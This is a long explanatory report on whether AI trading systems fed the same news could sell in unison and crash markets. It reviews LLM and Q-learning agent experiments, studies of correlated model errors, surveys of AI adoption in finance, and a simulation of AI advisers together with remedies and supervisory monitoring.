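| AP tweet, April 2013 | About 1% in minutes | False news | People or programs trading on the tweet and on falling prices | The truth came out |
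| Citigroup, May 2022 | Swedish index down about 8% in minutes | Typing mistake | Probably other traders' reactions | Trader cancelled the order |
| Tariff headline, April 2025 | A sharp rise and reversal in minutes | False news | People or programs trading on the headline and on rising prices | White House denial |

Only Knight's case began with a coding error, so Adrian's phrase "less from coding errors" overstates how much would change. Computers were already selling in sync nearly 40 years ago. But the official inquiries into these episodes describe programs that followed fixed rules, so their findings don't directly show whether AI systems would act alike.

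AI would change what can set off the selling. A portfolio insurer's model responded to prices, so somebody else had to sell first. An AI system that reads text can sell on a headline before the price has moved, and many kinds of headlines might prompt it to. Many funds could make their first sale at the same moment, instead of one after another as prices fall.

Selling by AI systems would also be harder to predict. People knew how portfolio insurance worked, and a week before the 1987 crash the Wall Street Journal reported fears that it "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". Anyone who knew the rule and how much money followed it could roughly estimate how much the insurers would sell after a 10% fall. But the owner of an AI system may not know how it will respond to a kind of news it has never processed before.

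Investigators might also have more trouble finding the sellers. In 1987 the ten largest sellers accounted for half of the index futures trading not done by market makers, and in 2010 a single company made the sale that the official report blamed. If several hundred AI-based funds each sold a modest amount, no order would stand out as the cause. Investigators would have to compare what all the funds did in the same few seconds, then establish whether the funds had relied on the same models or data.

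## Whether AI systems given the same information act alike

The programs involved in most past crashes followed fixed rules, so evidence about AI systems must come mainly from experiments. Researchers give several AI agents the same decision and count how many make the same choice. In the experiments so far, whether the agents act alike depends on how they learn and on whether their information clearly favors one choice.

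### A fund that investors can leave early

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank research bulletin published on 21 May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents play investors in a mutual fund. Each agent either redeems its share, handing it back to the fund for cash, or stays invested until a later payout.

In the full paper, *Ex Machina*, the fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can redeem. Suppose every share is worth $100. An investor who redeems gets $100, but the fund must sell $125 of assets to raise it because they are hard to sell quickly. The investors who stay bear the extra cost. The remaining assets then grow or shrink before those investors are paid. The table shows how much each of them gets.

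| Change in the fund's assets | No others redeem | 14 others redeem | 29 others redeem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of 10% | $90 | $81 | $59 |
| Growth of 10% | $110 | $99 | $72 |
| Growth of 60% | $160 | $144 | $105 |

Redeeming always pays $100. Whatever other investors do, an investor should redeem if the assets are going to fall by 10% and stay if they are going to grow by 60%.

At 10% growth, an investor's best choice depends on how many others redeem. Staying pays more than $100 if 13 or fewer do, and less otherwise. As with the banks deciding whether to run, either everyone staying or everyone redeeming can sustain itself, although all 30 investors do better when everyone stays. Both outcomes are possible when growth is between zero and a little over 50%.

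### What identical LLMs did

Anand and colleagues used one LLM, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, for all the investors. They sent it the same instructions separately for each investor, set the control for randomness to zero, and ran the exercise three times. When the fund's prospects were poor, every investor redeemed, and when they were very good, every investor stayed. In between, some redeemed and others stayed, although all had the same information.

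The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer helps explain the split. At 10% growth, some agents predicted that the other investors would stay, because that pays everyone best, and they stayed too. The agents that redeemed had predicted that the others would play safe, given each of them an even chance of redeeming, or prepared for the worst case. If each of the other 29 investors has an even chance of redeeming, 14 or 15 redeem on average, which is just enough to make staying the worse choice.

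Anand and colleagues trace these differences to tiny numerical variations between separate runs of the model. They hardly matter when a problem has one right answer, but at 10% growth these variations could lead the model to different predictions, because neither the instructions nor economic theory determined what the other investors would do.

The agents' disagreement is evidence against the simplest version of Adrian's warning, in which identical systems always make identical trades. But they disagreed only when the decision was close. In clear cases they all made the same choice, and a headline alarming enough to start a crash would probably be a clear case.

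The researchers then gave each agent a different, slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's prospects instead of the true figure, and the agents' reasoning became more alike. In the case the researchers examined closely, every agent adopted the same kind of rule: redeem if the estimate is below a certain level, and expect the others to do the same. When true growth was 10% and the estimates could be wrong by ten percentage points either way, 16 agents redeemed and 14 stayed, only because their estimates differed. When the estimates were much more accurate, the agents switched from staying to redeeming almost together as the fund's prospects worsened. Private data would keep such agents from acting alike only if the data differed a lot between firms.

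### What the Q-learning agents did

In separate runs, Anand and colleagues used Q-learning programs, which keep a score for each action and update it after every payoff. Thirty programs played the game 500,000 times, and the researchers repeated this training 25 times.

These programs acted together much more consistently than the LLMs. All of them redeemed when growth was below about 12% and stayed when it was higher. At 10% growth, they all took $100 when they could all have had $110. They behaved as if every other investor decided by coin toss, although nobody had programmed in that assumption.

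The researchers then added a risk of failure, so that instead of growing steadily, the fund either doubled its investors' money or lost all of it. With an 80% chance of doubling, a $100 share pays an average of $160 if everyone stays, and about $105 to an investor who stays when all 29 others leave. The LLMs worked out these averages and behaved much as before. The Q-learning programs tended to redeem until the chance of success reached about 85%, even though staying was the better choice at much lower chances of success.

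Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Much the same flaw led Dou and colleagues' programs to give up large orders. Each total loss cuts a program's score for staying by 10%, while its score for redeeming remains at 100. If the score for staying starts at 160, five losses in a row reduce it to about 94. After that, the program stays only in occasional random trials, which become rarer as training continues. The flaw raised profits in the trading simulations, but here it made all the programs poorer.

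The result depends on how the researchers set up the game and the training. When investors in a failed fund got back three-quarters of their money instead of nothing, the programs no longer redeemed in cases where staying was clearly better. Slower learning delayed the move towards redeeming. Anand and colleagues expect that continued random trials would correct the scores. They think few firms would pay to run such trials endlessly, but a firm that knew about the problem could at least test for it.

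The experiment was also limited to one LLM making a one-time decision, in three runs. It did not mix LLMs with Q-learning programs, as a real market might. The researchers used a second LLM to sort the first one's written reasoning into types of belief, and that reasoning may not fully match the computation behind each choice. The explanation for the split depends on this sorting, but the counts of who redeemed do not.

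### Ignoring the crowd but following the news

Hansen and Lee tested the narrower question of whether AI agents herd in the strict sense. They reran an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, in which the traders had been 32 finance professionals in London.

In this game an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private clue about its value, and the clue is right 70% of the time. Eight traders act one after another, and each can see the earlier trades. A trader whose clue points to 0 but who has watched five others buy might reasonably conclude that the others know better and buy too. Hansen and Lee gave the task to four LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model played four sessions, with eight agents in each.

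In the first version of the game, the price adjusts fully to each trade, so traders gain nothing by following the crowd. The AI agents bought on good clues and sold on bad ones in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. They made the same trade regardless of their clue in 9% of decisions, about half as often as the professionals, and each time they traded against the crowd.

In the second version, the price responds only a little to each trade, so following the crowd can be profitable. The AI agents followed their clues in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. No AI agent joined the crowd, although doing so would have been the better choice in 37% of decisions. In many of their written explanations, the agents calculated the asset's value from the clue alone and left out what the earlier trades revealed.

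The models did herd when Hansen and Lee's instructions told them that following the crowd was the best choice. With those instructions, they joined the crowd in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Trading firms would presumably want those higher earnings, so the models' reluctance to herd may disappear once firms adapt them to make money.

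Agents that never follow the crowd can still all sell at once if they receive the same information. Suppose an asset is worthless and 100 agents always act on their clues about it. If each has a separate clue, about 70 receive an unfavorable one and sell, while about 30 receive a favorable one and buy, so sales exceed purchases by about 40. If all 100 receive the same unfavorable clue, they all sell.

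By this reasoning, Hansen and Lee's result is only partly reassuring. The AI agents were steadier than the professionals because they stuck to their own information, but this would make them act more alike when everyone has the same information. If the agents in the second version had all received the same bad clue, at least 97% of them would have sold, judging by their usual behaviour. The professionals were much less consistent, so fewer of them would probably have sold at once. This is an inference, because the experiment never gave all the traders the same clue. Hansen and Lee also chose not to study what happens when many firms rely on one model.

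In one variation, the researchers changed the colours of the clues from white for good and blue for bad to red for good and green for bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then bought on every bad clue and sold on every good one, although the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. If every trader in a market had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of them would have misread the news in the same way, and a firm using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have profited from their mistake.

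### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The colour test suggests that using several models offers some protection. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much models differ in a far larger group. One comparison covered 71 LLMs answering about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and looked at cases where two models were both wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual models agreed 60% of the time on average. In a second comparison, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, random agreement would have been about 13%, and actual agreement was 42%.

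Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. But accurate models also made similar mistakes when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern continues, firms that each buy the best available model could end up with more similar systems as models improve. When one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

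In a hiring simulation in the same paper, 20 firms each used an LLM to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When each firm picked its LLM at random, about 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently. By analogy, if one trading system rates a company's results as bad, nearly all of them may do the same, even if they come from different suppliers.

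These figures partly overstate how much the models have in common. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, even to people, so models with nothing in common could still agree more often than chance. Exam questions and decisions about job applicants also differ greatly from trading. On the other hand, a study of mistakes leaves out the cases in which models agree because they are right, and firms can also sell together because they have all read bad news correctly.

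Hansen and Lee cite laboratory experiments by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025), in which LLMs forecasting prices gave less varied answers than human participants. They also cite work from the same year which found that LLMs tend to favour large companies' shares and bet against recent price trends. If many models bet against trends, this could help in a crash, since they would buy as prices fell.

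### Newer models in a bank run

The LLMs in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, September 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8. It did not repeat either central bank study, but one of its games is similar to the mutual fund experiment.

In that game, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw money from a bank. Withdrawals force the bank to sell assets at a discount, and the bank survives if enough depositors stay. In a second game, eight lenders decide over seven rounds whether to demand repayment from a borrower whose investments have not yet paid off. The agents could not communicate, and they saw the bank's or borrower's finances one round late. Each agent stated its probability of withdrawing or demanding repayment, and a computer used that probability to choose the action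 at random. All the agents in a run used the same model, and the researchers ran each game five times with each model.

| Model | Runs in which the bank survived | Runs in which the borrower repaid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-sol | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GLM | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MiniMax | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

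Five runs are too few to distinguish Qwen from MiniMax, but the difference between DeepSeek and the four models that lost the bank every time is hard to attribute to luck. In the lending game, however, DeepSeek failed every time and Claude Sonnet did best, so a supervisor could not use a single test to classify models as calm or nervous.

The bank could fail without every agent withdrawing. On average, depositors withdrew in about half of their decisions. Early withdrawals weakened the bank, which gave the remaining depositors more reason to leave, and the bank failed in 77% of the runs. This figure does not estimate how often real banks would fail, because Fu and colleagues set up the games to make failure a real possibility but avoidable.

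Models also responded differently to the same rule change. When depositors could form a coalition whose members committed to staying, the overall failure rate fell to 26%. In Claude Sonnet's five runs, the bank went from always failing to always surviving, while in GPT-terra's runs it still failed every time.

Results from simulated asset markets are also mixed. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the agents knew the asset's expected dividends and the interest rate, which is enough to work out its value. According to Hansen and Lee's summary, they tended to price the asset close to that value, so acting alike was harmless because they had enough information to find the right price. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which tested models including Google's Gemini, found behaviour so varied that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form.

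### When firms share a model

Firms that use the same model with the same instructions are likely to act alike when the news is clear. Anand and colleagues found this when the fund's prospects were plainly good or bad, and the colour test shows that it can also happen when the model is wrong. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that, in their mathematical model, the risk from a shared AI model cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents use it. This is the same effect as the shared part of funds' orders in the earlier arithmetic. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave measuring the effect in real markets to others.

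When a decision is close, copies of one model may choose differently, as DeepSeek's did. Supervisors should not rely on these differences for protection, since small changes to the information made the agents' reasoning similar again.

### When firms use different models

Using different models reduces the chance that a single quirk affects everyone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled colours that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not, and DeepSeek's depositors kept their money in the bank when those of four other models withdrew theirs. But the models' mistakes overlap much more than they would by chance, so ten models provide less variety than ten independent opinions.

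Hansen and Lee's two versions of the game suggest that how much models differ also depends on the task. In the first version, the share of decisions in which a model simply followed its clues ranged from 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98% for Llama 3. In the second, three of the four models did so every time and the fourth in 89% of decisions. A supervisor who compared models on the first task would have expected far more disagreement on the second than there was.

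### When firms give one model different instructions

Firms that rent the same LLM will not all give it the same instructions, which could make their trading more varied, but this seems to depend on what the instructions change. Hansen and Lee told their agents to act as a typical human, a professional trader, an automated adviser or a perfectly rational investor, and the agents traded in much the same way each time. The agents did not take the assigned character into account in their written reasoning. But telling them when it was profitable to follow the crowd changed their behaviour a great deal.

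Wording can also affect what AI agents choose when the decision stays the same. When Anand and colleagues removed mentions of funds and investors and called the options "Action A" and "Action B", fewer agents made the choice equivalent to redeeming. The researchers suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious. If so, firms that describe their tasks in ordinary financial terms may all be making their systems slightly more likely to sell.

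Other researchers have had more success in getting one LLM to produce different opinions. Anand and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bhagwat and colleagues, who prompted an LLM to assess company news in the character of different investors. The assessments varied by character, and they varied more for news that was followed by unusually heavy trading in the real market. This suggests that the variation reflected something real about how investors see the news. However, the LLM's task in this study was to form an opinion, while in Hansen and Lee's it was to trade on a clue with a known accuracy, which leaves less room for character to matter.

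Giving LLMs different goals should make firms' trades differ more reliably than only assigning them different personalities. After a fall in prices, an LLM told to restore a fixed mix of shares and bonds would buy shares, while the same LLM told to cut losses at 3% would sell. The trades would differ less if most firms set similar loss limits.

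## How much synchronised selling it would take to move a market

Even if many AI systems decide to sell in the same minute, prices will hardly move unless the systems control a lot of money and can trade it without human approval. AI is now common in finance, but few firms say they let AI agents place orders on their own.

### How many firms let AI place orders

The most detailed recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure was 75% in 2024, though the regulators warned that the two surveys covered different firms. A bank counts as using AI if its programmers have a coding assistant, so the 86% is a poor guide to AI use in trading.

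The regulators also asked 105 of the firms what they allow AI agents to do.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within rules set in advance | 46% |
| Act alone, but need human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, even counting plans for the next 12 months. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades alone, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while.

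These figures count firms, not money, so one large fund among the 2% could matter more than dozens of small ones. They also cover only agents, which leaves out much of the machine learning already in use. Adrian told the Sintra forum that high-frequency strategies, which make up part of the large volume that models trade in liquid markets, rely heavily on machine learning. Some AI systems have therefore been placing orders for years, mostly in narrow tasks. Systems that read the news, form a view and trade on it unsupervised are still rare.

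Earlier evidence pointed to faster change. The IMF reported in 2024 that the share of algorithmic-trading patent applications with AI content had risen from 19% in 2017 to more than 50% in every year since 2020, though patented inventions may never be used. The Stack reported that about one in 50 uses of AI in the regulators' 2024 survey involved fully autonomous decisions. The 2% in the table doesn't show that nothing has changed, because it counts firms rather than uses.

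*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of the financial firms it surveyed were adopting AI agents, though more than half of those were only running pilots. Four of the five most common uses of AI were back-office work.

### How many suppliers stand behind them

In the same survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. The shares add up to more than 100% because many firms use several suppliers, so OpenAI's 76% does not mean its models inform three-quarters of decisions.

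British firms bought 39% of their AI systems from outside suppliers in 2026, but they bought 53% of the systems they considered highly important this way, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网.

Three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that British firms reported, but sharing servers mainly creates a risk of outages. Whether firms trade alike depends more on who supplies their models. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of reported relationships, compared with 73% for the top three cloud suppliers.

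### A simulated market of AI advisers

Households could become a large source of AI-directed trading. Paperjam reported that economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, warned in 2025 that investing with AI could encourage herding among ordinary investors. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, independent researcher Kohli (2026) tries to estimate how much damage such investors could do. Kohli simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage money for thousands of clients.

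Each agent runs on a model from one of several providers. It forms a view of 20 shares by combining an opinion common to all models, an opinion specific to its provider and something specific to its client. It also expects recent price trends to continue. The agent revises its client's preferred holdings only when it talks with the client. The chance of a conversation is 10% after a flat day and 40% after a market move twice the usual size.

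Each agent checks risk every day, whether or not the client is paying attention. Half of the agents follow a volatility target, so they cut a client's shares when prices swing too much. If the market's volatility doubles from its usual level of about 20% a year, these agents cut a client's shares from 60% of their money to about 30%. Another rule, used by 30% of the agents, halves a client's shareholding once the client's portfolio is 15% below its peak. The agents trade on the same day.

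Kohli uses a square-root rule for price impact, so four times as much selling lowers the price only twice as far. Suppose a share usually moves 2% a day. Sales equal to a quarter of a day's normal trading would lower its price by 1%, and sales equal to a full day's trading would lower it by 2%. The impact also grows when volatility rises, and it fades as other investors gradually absorb the sales.

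The simulated markets use 8,312 days of real returns on 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. Kohli rearranged these returns in blocks averaging 20 days, which preserves the tendency of bad days to cluster. The agents' share of the market is an assumption, usually 5% and at most 15%. It is based partly on a survey of 938 American investors in March 2026, in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with their portfolios. Neither figure measures how often AI placed the order. In a market worth $60 trillion, 5% would be $3 trillion, almost nine times the $344.6 billion that one of the largest digital platforms advises on.

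### Why a million agents may count as two investors

Kohli calculates how much variety there is in the agents' opinions. Let H be the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares, so that H is 1 if one provider serves everybody and 0.1 if ten providers have equal shares. Let c be the part of the variation in models' opinions that all models share, and h the part of each agent's opinion that comes from its own client's circumstances. The average correlation between two agents' opinions is then

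r = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H].

Two agents' opinions are correlated partly because all models have something in common and partly because the two may use the same provider. If r is the correlation between any two agents, then as the number of agents grows, the variance of their average opinion approaches that of 1/r independent investors.

In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, which makes H about 0.66. With c at 0.48 and h at 0.4, r is 0.49, and the agents amount to about two independent investors, however many there are. Companies that buy access to models spread their spending more evenly, although three providers still receive 88% of it. At that concentration the agents amount to 2.7 investors. Even if every agent had a different provider, they would amount to only 3.5, because the common part, c, would remain. Kohli calls this limit the "monoculture floor".

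The floor is only as reliable as c and h. Kohli takes c from another team's experiments with LLMs but assumes h. If personal circumstances accounted for 80% of each agent's opinion instead of 40%, the agents would amount to about six investors.

### How much the agents' rules add to a fall

A second formula, the "synchronized-liquidation multiplier", describes how the agents' selling rules enlarge a fall that something else has started. It works like the feedback arithmetic for funds in general, but it includes the agents' share of the market:

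total fall = first fall / (1 − κ), where κ = α × π × ε × λ/D.

Here α is the share of the market that agents hold, and π is the fraction of their holdings managed under a common selling rule. Under that rule, agents sell a fraction ε of those holdings for each unit fall in prices. The last term, λ/D, is the fall in prices from selling a given fraction of the market.

Suppose agents hold 5% of the market and half of their money follows a rule that sells 1% of a client's wealth after each 1% fall. Suppose also that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%. Then κ = 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 × 5 = 0.125, and a 4% fall grows to 4.6%. If agents held 20% of the market, κ would be 0.5 and the same fall would grow to 8%. At 40%, κ would reach 1 and the formula would give no limit to the fall.

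The formula assumes that price impact grows in proportion to sales. Under the square-root rule, each additional sale lowers the price by less, and Kohli found that the market did not collapse at any agent share up to 15%. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' own trading lowered the index by at least 0.6% when they held 1% of the market, 1.4% when they held 5% and 2.2% when they held 15%. Doubling the agents' share therefore made these losses about 40% larger. The estimates are rough, since other runs at the 5% baseline gave a figure close to 2%.

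Speed also mattered. Kohli compared the AI agents with a traditional automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. In the worst periods, the AI agents caused a fall 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. But they barely changed the market's overall volatility, which was 19.5% a year without them and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market.

A fall of 1.4% over a week is not a crash, but the agents can cause a much larger fall when volatility jumps. If they hold 5% of the market and half of them sell half their shares, they sell 1.25% of the market's value. Kohli assumes that a year's trading equals the market's total value, so this is about three days' normal trading. With shares moving 4% a day instead of 2%, the square-root rule gives a fall of about 7%, spread over several days.

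### What the agents would have done in past crises

Kohli also replayed the actual returns from seven periods of falling prices and added the agents. The table shows how far an equally weighted index of the 20 shares fell without the agents, and how many percentage points the agents added to the fall.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Added by agents with 5% of the market | Added by agents with 10% |
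|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 2000–01, end of the dot-com boom | 26.3% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 2008, global financial crisis | 67.8% | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2020, COVID-19 | 39.7% | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| 2022, bear market | 17.8% | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The agents did the most harm in 2020, when prices fell quickly and volatility soared. In 2008 they sold early and began buying again before the market reached its lowest point, which made the final fall slightly smaller. When they held 10% of the market, they still pushed prices down by as much as 6% during the decline. The figures for 2018 and 2022 are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

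The simulation advances one trading day at a time, so these replays cannot show a flash crash, in which agents sell within seconds and market makers withdraw within hours. It is better evidence about a two-week decline than about the ten-minute fall Adrian has in mind.

### Why similar opinions crowd some shares but spare the index

Surprisingly, the worst falls in the index in Kohli's simulation were no larger when all the agents used one model provider than when they used many. When agents acted strongly on their opinions, the falls were smaller with a single provider (1.4%) than with fully independent opinions (about 2%).

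The main reason is that an opinion about shares is usually a preference for some over others. If every agent's model ranks drug companies above banks, the agents all sell bank shares, which fall, and buy drug company shares, which rise, but little money leaves the market. When Kohli made the agents act more strongly on their opinions, the largest five-day moves in individual shares grew from 3.9% to 4.9%, while the worst falls in the index stayed about the same. To lower the whole index, agents must move from shares into cash together, and in this simulation their risk rules usually make them do it.

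The square-root rule explains why shared opinions even seemed to reduce the fall in prices. Suppose agents have crowded into share A and out of share B, leaving unabsorbed orders worth a quarter of a day's trading in each, so that A is 1% too high and B is 1% too low. Now the risk rules make them sell 24% of a day's trading in both. A falls by 0.8% and B by 0.4%, an average of 0.6%. Without the earlier crowding, each would have fallen by almost 1%. Selling A undoes the earlier buying, and further sales of B have less effect because B already has so many unabsorbed sell orders.

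It would be unwise to rely on the apparent benefit of shared opinions, because it mostly disappeared when Kohli replaced the square-root rule with proportional impact. But concentration still did not make the index falls worse, so that part of the finding is better supported.

### When everyone receives the same wrong information

The concentration of agents among providers mattered a great deal in a separate test, in which Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days. In a real market, a misread announcement or a tampered data feed might cause such an error. The index fell by about 1.05% when the affected provider served 80% of agents, by 0.67% when it served 40%, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers.

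Having a wider variety of providers did not help when the error reached all of them. The index fell by 1.22% with today's concentrated market shares and by 1.28% with ten equal providers. The size of both falls depends on how large an error Kohli chose to inject, so the comparison is more informative than either figure.

Adrian's warning is closer to this test than to the rest of the simulation. A headline about interest rates or war changes the outlook for nearly all shares, so agents that read it alike will want to sell the market as a whole. Using ten providers instead of one will limit the damage if one model misunderstands the news, but it will not spread out the selling if the news is bad and every model reads it correctly. Even the protection against mistakes is weaker than the number of providers suggests if, as Kim and colleagues found, models from different companies tend to make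 the same ones.

Adrian's advice that authorities should not favour a short list of approved AI providers still makes sense, since it limits the effect of a faulty model or an outage, but it would not prevent firms with different models from selling under the same risk rule.

### What reduced the selling

Kohli tried several remedies on the same simulated markets, with agents holding 5%. The table shows how each changed the worst five-day falls in the index.

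| Remedy | Change in the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of today's concentration | No measurable change |
| More weight on each client's circumstances | 3% to 6% larger |
| Random noise added to each agent's opinion | Up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over 5 days | 24% smaller |
| Trades spread over 10 days | 36% smaller |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | 52% smaller with the widest spread |
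| A limit on agents' trading when their combined orders are large | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Five-day trading, varied settings and a limit together | 63% smaller |

With varied settings, one client's agent might cut its shareholding after a 12% loss and another's after an 18% loss. Every client still has protection, but the agents no longer sell on the same day. The strictest trading limit applied on more than half of all days, which would be hard to defend. When the three measures were combined, a looser limit applied on only 0.7% of days, because the other two had already spread out most of the selling.

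The best remedy depended on the rule that caused the selling. For agents with volatility targets, varied settings reduced the worst falls by 65%, while slower trading reduced them by 19%. These agents react to the same rise in volatility however slowly they trade, so varying their reactions helps more. For agents that sell after losses, slower trading reduced the falls by 34%. Varied settings made no clear difference, because the agents' clients held different amounts of shares and so already reached the 15% loss at different times.

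In the replay of 2020 with agents holding 10% of the market, the combination reduced the extra fall from 8.6 to 2.5 percentage points. It worked about equally well under 14 alternative assumptions, and Kohli found no measurable cost to clients.

Kohli also looked for a measurement that supervisors could use as an early warning. An index based on the agents' combined daily orders, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in later falls across simulated markets that Kohli had set aside for testing, while the concentration of providers explained none of it. Platforms could report the combined orders as totals with random noise added, so that nobody could identify a client's trades. However, all the test markets followed the same basic rules as the market that inspired the index, so its value in a real market is unknown.

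### What the result depends on

Kohli concludes that shared selling rules are more dangerous to the index than shared models, but this result largely follows from the simulation's design. The agents' opinions mostly move money from one share to another, while their risk rules move it out of shares altogether. Shared models would matter more if real LLMs often turned pessimistic about the whole market together. Kohli's agents are also simple formulas, not LLMs, and nobody has measured how many real AI advisers follow volatility targets or sell after losses.

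The other investors in the simulation are even simpler. They appear only in the rule for price impact, where they absorb 5% of the agents' outstanding orders each day. At that rate, a sale's effect on the price takes more than five weeks to fall by half. Real bargain hunters might buy much sooner if they realised the selling came from a mechanical rule. They might also stay out of the market, or sell first to buy back more cheaply from the agents. Kohli acknowledges that such traders could make the falls smaller or larger.

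In one test, Kohli let other investors retreat in turbulent markets, so that the agents' orders had up to twice their usual impact, and the worst falls grew to about 2.5%. When the impact could rise to three times its usual level, one of three simulated markets collapsed completely. A runaway fall, which the square-root rule had seemed to rule out, can therefore happen if enough buyers withdraw. The remedies kept all three markets stable.

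### Whether other models agree

Several models give more reason to worry about shared AI. Kohli cites a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which more capable LLMs traded more alike, leaving a risk that no mixture of models could remove. But their market had a single asset, so agents that lost faith in it could not buy another, and every shared opinion put pressure on the whole market. In the fund experiment by Anand and colleagues, investors likewise can only stay or leave. These results conflict with Kohli's less than they seem to, because they describe a decision to get out, which a frightening headline might prompt.

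Kohli's formula for opinions is also compatible with Nagaraj and Lee's proof that the risk from a shared model cannot fall below a certain level. Kohli disputes only the step from similar opinions to a market-wide sale. Unlike Kohli's agents, Danielsson and Uthemann's banks can sell because they expect others to. If Kohli's agents could do the same, they might start selling before any of their risk rules required it.

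Kedrosky's simulation reached a tipping point when AI systems made up about 6% of the market, but in Kohli's main simulations the damage grew steadily with the agents' share. The difference may be because only Kedrosky's systems adapted to one another.

There is a more serious disagreement about how far selling lowers prices. In Kohli's simulation, selling 0.4% of the market's value in a day lowers prices by about one ordinary day's move. Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate for 1987 implies that portfolio insurers' sales, which came to only 0.2% of the market's value on the worst day, lowered prices by about 17%. If they are right, AI systems holding far less than 5% of the market could cause a serious fall.

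## What central banks can monitor and what can stop a crash

If Kyle and Obizhaeva are right that small sales can move a whole market a long way, supervisors cannot wait until AI systems control a large part of the market. The monitoring, data collection and stress tests that Adrian asked for in July could help authorities see a crash coming. To stop a crash already under way, they would need other tools, most of which are older than LLMs.

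### Watching AI-driven strategies

To monitor an AI system's trading strategy, a supervisor needs to know which trades the system chose, how much money follows the strategy, and what would make the system sell. The firm that runs the system has this information, while regulators have part of the trading record. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require investment firms to report each transaction by the end of the next working day, with a code for any algorithm that made the decision or carried out the order. In the US, exchanges and brokers built the Consolidated Audit Trail under an SEC rule to record orders in shares and options across the market.

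The European code shows that an algorithm made a decision, but not whether the algorithm learns from data, which LLM it uses or how large a loss would make it sell. If a fund manager follows an LLM's advice and types in the order, the record shows a human decision. Fund management companies generally don't have to report their trades. Their brokers do, usually without knowing what system chose the trades.

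Danielsson and Uthemann propose an AI registry, in which financial firms would document every AI system they use for critical work. This would supply the missing information about which systems firms use, but entries could quickly go out of date because a firm can change a system's behaviour in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions. Keeping track of these systems will be harder if agents also trade for customers. Business Quarter reported that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked in November how a firm would establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

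For now, the Bank mostly watches and talks to firms. Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet. If it became worried, it would tend to approach the firms first and then the regulators, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. This approach could work if funds build up similar holdings over several months, but it is far too slow once they start selling.

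### Estimating whether funds trade together

To map correlation risk, a supervisor needs time-stamped trades from many funds and a list of the funds that use AI. Supervisors have many of the trades but no reliable list. They need the list because every purchase is somebody else's sale, so the net purchases of all traders in a market always add up to zero, however closely the AI-based funds moved together.

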